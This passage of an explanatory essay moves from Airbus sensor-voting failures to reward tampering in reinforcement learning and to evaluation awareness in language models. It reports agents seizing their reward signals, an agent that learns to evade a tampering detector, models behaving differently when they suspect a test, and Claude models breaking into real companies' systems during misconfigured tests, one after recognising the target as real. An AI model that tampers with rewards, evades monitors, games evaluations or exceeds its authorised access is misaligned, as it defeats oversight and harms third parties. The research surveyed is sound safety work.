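This rule can reject a correct sensor when the other two give the same wrong value. Call the wrong value a and the correct value t. The average is (2a + t)/3, so the two faulty sensors each deviate from it by |a − t|/3 and the correct one by 2|a − t|/3. The correct sensor deviates twice as much, so it reaches the threshold first. On the A321, the computers rejected the air data unit connected to sensor 3 about a minute after the protection had acted. The rejection therefore did not cause the descent, which came from relying on sensors 1 and 2, but it did remove the only correct source.

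The fault display also listed sensor 3. Technicians on the ground, in contact with the crew by text message, first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary, which changed nothing. After reviewing the values from all three sensors, which the aircraft had sent them automatically, they suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 8:59 the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. With the third unit already rejected, the flight computers left normal law, the protection ended, and the pilots no longer had to pull on the stick. The aircraft landed safely.

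Afterwards, the manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage. A test on the ground could therefore have passed instruments that had failed in the air. Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001) emphasise in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* that a calibration is valid only under certain conditions.

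### Comparisons with a different kind of instrument

When several vanes freeze together, an instrument that works on another principle may reveal the fault. In steady air, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose above the horizon) minus the angle of its flight path. At the first stall warning on flight 888T, the nose was 18.6 degrees up. In the previous seven seconds, the aircraft had lost about 30 feet at a little over 100 knots, so its path sloped down by about 1.4 degrees. The angle of attack was therefore about 20 degrees, while the blocked vanes still indicated about 4. That gap is far too large to be normal, even after correcting the vane readings for the way the fuselage disturbs the air. This calculation also relies on an assumption, because rising or sinking air would change the result.

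In 2016 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered new flight computers for the A320 family that were better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. FlightGlobal reports that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that a revised monitoring system on the larger A330 had still missed some blockages, and Airbus upgraded the software again.

Adding protection to the sensors can also introduce a shared fault. EASA had proposed a cone-shaped cover plate to keep ice crystals away from the angle-of-attack vanes. It withdrew the proposal after all the vanes on an A330 with such plates became blocked during a climb, which left no working vane to compare the others against. EASA suspected that the plates might have made the problem worse.

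The computer that compares the sensors can also fail. In November 2025 EASA issued an emergency directive after an A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that investigators linked the event to data corruption from intense solar radiation, and that Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunctioning elevator aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. The same type of computer monitored the three vanes on the Lufthansa flight. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that airlines had to fix the affected units before the aircraft flew again.

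## Agents that can change what their sensors report

The ice in the Airbus vanes was unrelated to the flight computers' goals. Bias in a gyroscope or a tilt sensor is also unrelated to the goals of the system using it, and the checks on these instruments depend on that. The checks may fail when an agent can act on its own sensors and benefits from a particular reading.

Suppose the robot in the closed room must keep the room at 22 degrees, and its designers judge it by its thermometer. It can produce a reading of 22 by heating the room or by warming only the thermometer. The second is tampering, which means changing a measurement without changing the thing it is supposed to measure.

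Tampering with a sensor need not deceive the robot. The observation rule of a POMDP already depends on the agent's action, so the robot can account for having just warmed the thermometer. If a warmed thermometer reads 22 whether the room is warm or cold, the reading has probability one under both hypotheses, and the robot's belief about the room does not change. A robot whose goal is a warm room therefore gains nothing by tampering and loses the use of its thermometer.

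Tampering does help the robot achieve its goal if that goal is a reading of 22 rather than a temperature of 22. Tampering can also be a problem if the robot has to learn its goal from a signal that its own actions can alter. Both can happen in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, because the reward reaches the agent as another sensor reading.

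### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what very capable agents would do if they had complete control over their inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program d for the box. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

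o = d(oᵉ).

At first, d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace d with any other program, including one that ignores oᵉ. The box is an abstraction, but Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find some way to control its own inputs.

Their agents are variants of AIXI and differ only in what counts as utility and in how they weight the future:

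- The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its reward, a number from 0 to 1 that forms part of each observation.
- The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a fixed condition. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible by some future time. Its utility rises as the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history falls.

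The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

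p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that already expects r = 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects r = 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence. Suppose reaching the goal in the inner environment takes ten steps, while the shortest series of observations that satisfies the condition takes three. Because each step halves the value, the box is the better choice once its probability exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

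The box is useful to the prediction-seeking agent because it can make observations simple. The agent makes far fewer errors before it learns that its world contains a box than it would make while learning everything about the inner environment. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to produce a predictable sequence and avoid further errors.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely environments, eight of which contain a box. If it always writes its own observations, they fit all eight environments with a box, so at least half of the prior weight remains. If it lets observations through from the inner environment, it may narrow the eight down to one, which leaves a sixteenth of the weight. The argument strictly concerns an agent that already knows its true environment and acts to make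 its record as informative as possible. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

They conclude that the other agents are interested only in some inner value and not in the environment. Formally, though, the knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on its history of actions and observations. It behaves differently because an agent can't learn about the world from observations it wrote itself, just as the robot learns nothing from a thermometer it has just warmed. This protection applies only when the goal is knowledge. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep a room at 22 degrees, and a screen of static might suit it well, since each unpredictable pixel rules out programs that predicted something else.

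Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original program. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has set the box to give full reward, it can lose only the program that uses the box. It can still watch for threats because it replaces only the reward in each observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace observations of the world, so they must balance using the box against seeing danger coming.

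Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions as one remedy, in which the agent computes its utility from its model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. The robot would then value a warm room in its model, and it would gain nothing by warming the thermometer because the model would include that tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The paper acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

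That reply is fair, but a robot that cannot distinguish a 22-degree room from a 20-degree room with a faulty thermometer also cannot tell how much utility it is getting. Hibbard's proposal removes the incentive to tamper if the designers can specify the goal in terms of the model, but it does not help the robot verify the model.

### Learning a goal from corrupted rewards

Ring and Orseau's agents know their utility functions from the start. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that has to discover which states of the world are good, using rewards that may be wrong. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has a finite set of states and actions, a rule for moving between states, and three further elements:

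- the true reward R(s), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good state s really is;
- a corruption function C, which may distort the reward differently in each state;
- the observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)), which is the number the agent receives in state s.

The model covers accidents as well as deliberate tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Its observed reward was high, but its true reward was zero. They also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

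The performance measure is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent can expect than the best policy for its environment would earn. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

Their "no free lunch" theorem makes two assumptions. The possible rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and the class M of possible environments includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

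Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In other words, no policy can reduce the worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one that replaces the true reward R(s) of every state with 1 − R(s). The second environment's corruption function first undoes this reversal and then distorts the reward as before. The two environments produce the same observed rewards, so the agent behaves identically in both.

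In the environment with the largest gap between the best possible total reward, B, and the worst, W, an agent that earns G has a regret of B − G. Over N steps in the mirror image, the agent earns N − G and the best policy earns N − W, so the agent's regret is G − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, the regret of the worst policy, so one of them must be at least half of that.

The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it cannot tell which one it is in or which behavior would achieve its purpose. The house robot does badly by standing in the shower if the shower's reward is corrupt, and does badly by baking cakes if the reward for cakes is corrupt and the shower really is good. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

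Limiting the amount of corruption may not be enough to prevent large losses. For example, an agent might be able to move freely between ten states that show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with at most two of them corrupt. An ordinary agent settles in the state that shows 1. But that state's true reward could be 0.1, while the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent would then get 0.9 less than it could have at every step from then on.

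Everitt and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly as one that maximizes observed reward. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent will almost always prefer one of them, and that state is the worst one in some environment consistent with its observations. This is a worst-case result, so the agent could still do well on average if its prior beliefs about corruption were accurate, but it cannot check those beliefs from the rewards alone.

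### Judging a state from somewhere else

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward signal there is corrupt, the agent can observe a falsely high reward and get no evidence from other states that it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" learning, in which the agent can also learn about the rewards of states it is not in. The agent might watch a person who knows the task, receive careful human evaluations, or read stories that convey what people value.

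Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and a corrupt state may misreport any state's reward. The pair (0, 1) below means the reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

| What the agent can observe | Report in state 1 | Report in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current state's reward | State 1 has reward 0 | State 2 has reward 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
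| Both states' rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

When the agent sees only the current state's reward, it can rule out only (1, 0), because that would require both reports to be false. When both states report both rewards and agree on (0, 1), the agent can rule out every other answer, because the assumption excludes both states being corrupt. If they had disagreed about state 2's reward, the agent could not have told which report was correct.

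The general theorem gives conditions under which the agent can settle disagreements between reports. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other in finite expected time, and at most q states may be corrupt outside a set the designers have made safe. The agent must also be able to observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. Under these conditions, the agent can follow some exploration policy to learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. If q is 2, five reports on a state are enough, because at least three of them are correct and agree. Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent that maximises expected true reward then has an average regret per step that tends to zero.

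A common-cause failure can defeat the majority vote among states, just as it can defeat the vote among an aircraft's vanes. If one fault corrupts more than q states, the majority may be wrong. The assumption that at most q states are corrupt is plausible for a sensor that short-circuits only in the shower, but less plausible for a human evaluator whose bias would lead to the same mistake wherever the agent was. Everitt and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

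The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, since the corruption affects only rewards. A delusion box could also falsify the agent's information about its state. The agent might then count five reports from one corrupt state as reports from five different states.

Another approach is to limit the damage from corrupt rewards without eliminating them. A quantiliser chooses at random from a set of good options instead of always taking the apparent best. If 100 states show a high reward and two of them are corrupt, it will pick a corrupt one 2% of the time, whereas an agent that seeks the highest reward may go straight to one. Everitt and colleagues find that this can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

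### Two explanations of the same reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward even if every reward had been correct. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in an article on the news site The Decoder. Imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

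- On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and so depends on the state of the world.
- On the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both models predict every reward perfectly, so the rewards give no evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ only when the number on the box differs from the number the camera records. If the agent causes such a difference, its reward will match the camera's number, which refutes the distal model. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would then focus on what the camera records and disregard the box.

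The agent can tell these models apart by acting, so they are not strictly observationally equivalent. But with the magic box, the action that distinguishes the hypotheses is itself tampering, whereas dipping a thermometer in ice to decide between two hypotheses leaves the thermometer working. The designers also fixed the result in advance by building the agent to receive whatever number the camera delivers. The agent learns correctly where its rewards come from, but learns nothing from this about what the designers wanted.

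The prediction that an agent would run this test depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can, so it will consider the proximal model.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. The test costs little, whichever model is true.

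For example, suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and a test would reduce its reward by one unit. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera would raise its reward by 0.2 per step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2 units, so the test is worthwhile. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is only 0.2 units, so the agent does better to leave the camera alone.

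Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for resources. The agent could always use more energy to protect its camera, so they reach the much stronger conclusion that it would leave none for humans. This part of the argument concerns power more than measurement, and someone could reject it while accepting that the agent would test its reward.

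Critics have questioned whether an agent that understands the source of its reward must pursue it. A monk may expect a drug to be more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it because he doesn't want his goals to change. Training by reward might similarly produce an agent that cares about something other than reward. Cohen replies that some tasks, such as playing an unfamiliar video game, require an agent to work out what produces reward during the task. He argues that an agent must deliberately seek reward to do well at such tasks. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the agent would treat reward as its goal everywhere else.

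The third assumption also depends on the agent's experience. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards very simply as the result of winning at chess. The proximal explanation would require it to imagine a computer in a wider world, so it might give that explanation almost no weight. Cohen accepts this example but expects most advanced agents to need a model of the real world to be useful, and such a model already contains computers and cameras.

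Designers can also try to make the assumptions false. The calculation above shows why an agent that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to run the test. An agent that stops learning before deployment cannot use the result, and an agent that strongly prefers familiar actions may never run it. Each of these measures has a drawback, because people often want agents that plan ahead, keep learning and find new solutions.

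There is some evidence that capable agents investigate where their scores come from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents in a security evaluation had acted mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### A reward made of blocks

Most simulated environments cannot show whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because the reward travels through a channel that no action can affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind removed this channel in *REALab* (2020), a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is a number stored as the distance between two blocks in that world, so moving a block changes the number the agent receives.

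The simulator records both the number the feedback system writes and the number the agent reads, and the difference between them measures how corrupt the feedback is. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order. For example, an agent might knock into a block while looking for apples. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a suitable baseline.

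*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this world to test a remedy related to decoupled learning. Its agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and has no reason to set up future opportunities to tamper. In ordinary approval learning, the supervisor rates the action the agent takes. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

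For example, suppose the agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the supervisor rates the action taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent instead asks the supervisor to rate an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions, so working scores 6, tampering scores 5, and the agent learns to work.

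The general proof has the same structure. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true approval, and c the corruption. Write g(k) for the change in the agent's parameters that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent chooses k independently of the action that causes the corruption. E[g(k)] is zero because the action probabilities must add to one, so scaling every action's probability by the same factor has no net effect. The corruption therefore drops out on average.

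The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, an agent in the example that tampered half the time would see an average rating of 5 for tampering and 1 for working. Tampering would have the higher average rating whenever the agent already did it more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues note that many realistic kinds of corruption do not satisfy their assumption.

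In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door the agent had to unlock was worth 10 points and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the number written and the number read ever differed by more than 10. Uesato and colleagues evaluated each trained agent over 5,000 episodes and generally averaged the results of two training runs. Some agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and others used policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

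| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

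The agent in the last row learned from true rewards, so it gained nothing from moving the blocks. Its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate. The standard agent without a secure channel largely ignored the apples. Its tampering rate varied by 20% between training runs, so 78% is only a rough figure, but it still tampered far more often than the other agents.

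Much of the improvement came from approval alone. Among the Q-learning agents, approval lowered the figure from 78% to 26%, and decoupling lowered it further to 12%. The agents that learned from ordinary approval mostly collected apples, but tampered when their route happened to take them close to a block. Uesato and colleagues warn that planning one step at a time may help less in other tasks, because a single action could have much larger effects.

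The supervisor was also unusually good. It was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval accurately reflected long-term consequences. The experiment shows that decoupling removes much of the incentive to tamper when someone can supply such approval, but not that people could supply it for a task they don't know how to do.

### Trying to detect tampering

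The tampering detector in the second row of the table was a neural network trained on episodes the researchers had labelled. When they tested it on a standard agent that was not in its training data, it detected every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place. The agent lost reward when the detector gave a high probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability exceeded 50%. The agent eventually learned to evade the detector, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode early.

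A thermometer's error rate last week is usually a good guide to its error rate today. But the detector's record was a poor guide because training rewarded the new agent for finding cases that the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues still see a use for detectors alongside decoupled approval. When they added the detector to the agent with a secure reward channel, accidental disturbance fell from 6% to 2% of episodes.

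When several instruments all indicate that a task has succeeded, they may be right, or an AI system may have changed every reading. Comparing the readings cannot distinguish these cases, so a detector needs other evidence. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues created datasets to represent this problem and tested several techniques on them. One technique uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activity, to look for evidence of tampering. They found that simple techniques did better than their baselines but left considerable room for improvement. They said that datasets closer to real tampering in structure and difficulty had yet to be built.

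Labeling episodes is especially difficult outside a simulation. The researchers could label an episode in REALab because the simulator kept both the number written and the number read. The designers of the robot in the closed room have only the reading. They need a second thermometer, out of the robot's reach, to find out whether the robot heated the room or the first thermometer.

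## AI agents judging whether their surroundings are a test

The robot's designers can use a second thermometer to find out what it does while they are checking. But if the robot can tell when they are checking, it might heat the room only then and warm the first thermometer the rest of the time. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have the same problem when they test a model before release. The results apply to real use, or deployment, only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

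A model that judges whether its situation is real or a test is making a measurement from inside that situation. It can rely only on its training and the text it receives: instructions, messages, and the output of any tools it can use. If it mistakes a test for reality, its testers get useful results, but if it mistakes reality for a test, it may do real damage, as happened to three organisations in 2026.

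### What gives a test away

Many tests are easy to recognise from their format. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. Its written reasoning relied largely on exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". A model may also remember a published test from its training data, as *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) discusses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that its stronger models also notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

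The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the cues that can reveal a test into those in the task and those in the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used tasks from the institute's own use of a coding assistant and ran them in a test environment, so that any remaining cues came mainly from the environment. Cues in the task may be impossible to remove, because many of the dangers AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model given such work has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

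As with the robot's hypotheses about its thermometer, each cue multiplies the odds that a session is a test by a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is how many times more often the cue occurs in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of the sessions from ordinary tests as tests, but also 5.38% of real conversations, many of them from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A label of "test" therefore multiplies the odds by about 18. If half of all sessions are tests, the label is right about 95% of the time. If only one in a hundred is a test, it is right about 16% of the time. An agent can't tell from the session which of these proportions applies.

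Testers can reduce the factor of 18 by making tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user message and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulations as tests at most 2.6 times as often as real conversations. If the factor fell to one for every possible cue, whatever the agent did, the test and deployment would be observationally equivalent, and no cue would change the agent's initial odds that it was being tested.

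Tests are hardest to make realistic for agents that use tools, because the tools have to respond as the real world would. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, the original session, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The result shows only that one model couldn't tell the two apart when it read a finished record. An agent inside the session could choose actions to expose the simulation, such as requesting information that the simulator cannot supply.

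A test of a single decision is easier to make realistic, since it needs to be realistic only until the model decides. Testers can also use the model's own judgement to make a test harder to detect. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a simulator drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model suggests how to make them more realistic, and the test continues with the most convincing version.

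### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best overall score was 0.83, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

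Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for how well they worked on one model. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, some of them indirect, such as whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions were different.

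Li and colleagues also found a fault in this kind of measurement. In one experiment, all six models acting as judges rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Differences in which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when they should have explained none. The judges were partly responding to writing style. A test-maker who mixed real conversations from several models could therefore get a misleading score, or even rank the judges in the wrong order.

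The method also depends on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question while working, so other researchers look for unprompted remarks in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of one set of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

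Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it may recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six openly available models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. This result does not establish whether a model's remarks about itself match its internal states.

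### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. After the training, the two models, o3 and o4-mini, mentioned being in a test more often. This made the improvement in their behaviour harder to interpret, because some of it might have come from recognising the tests. To investigate, the researchers altered the models' reasoning. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, they found that reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. So at least part of the good behaviour depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

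More recent evidence shows that models can also behave worse in a test than in real work. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, cited by OpenAI, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, yet they did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

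Success depended on which test the models thought they were taking. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed the test's aim, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a warning then looked like something to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

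Models also differ in how they react to the same information. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, to which one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one environment.

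Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge model score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use than in the tests.

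OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra is less likely than the previous model to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a fall in written metagaming would be weak evidence that the model had stopped recognising tests.

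### Three breaches during misconfigured tests

In all these experiments, the testers knew which sessions were real, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which its testers did not. After OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The main evidence for what the models wrote and did is still Anthropic's own statement, on which PBS based its report.

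In each test, the model had to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that their environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but did not tell them where they could and could not look. The machines were connected to the internet without either company's knowledge, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

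The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and broke in. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic, the model's written reasoning shows that in all four runs it eventually recognised the system as real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

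Anthropic does not say what led Opus 4.7 to recognise that the company was real. Its account of the other two runs is also unclear, because it first attributes the "part of the exercise" reasoning to two runs, but its later analysis gives that as the reason whenever a model recognised a real system and continued. This matters because a model that attacks a real company believing it has permission makes a different mistake from one that attacks believing it has none.

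In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry used by programmers worldwide. It went to great lengths to do so, including creating an email account and trying to get money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from these obstacles that this was no longer just a test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's systems.

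Mythos 5 had considered early on that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package would in that case be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

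Neither reason was good evidence of a test. A model's training data ends before its release, so it should expect to see later dates and unfamiliar organisations in the real world too. Both cues therefore have a likelihood ratio close to one. The model was right that the authorities were unfamiliar to it and that the year was 2026, but it drew the wrong inference. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the test. Anthropic does not report how confident the model was, or whether it weighed the difficulty of getting an email account as evidence that the internet was real.

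The third incident involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. For most of the run it treated the machines as simulated. It then noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic's account omits the model's reasoning about the earlier machines and how much it did between breaking in and stopping.

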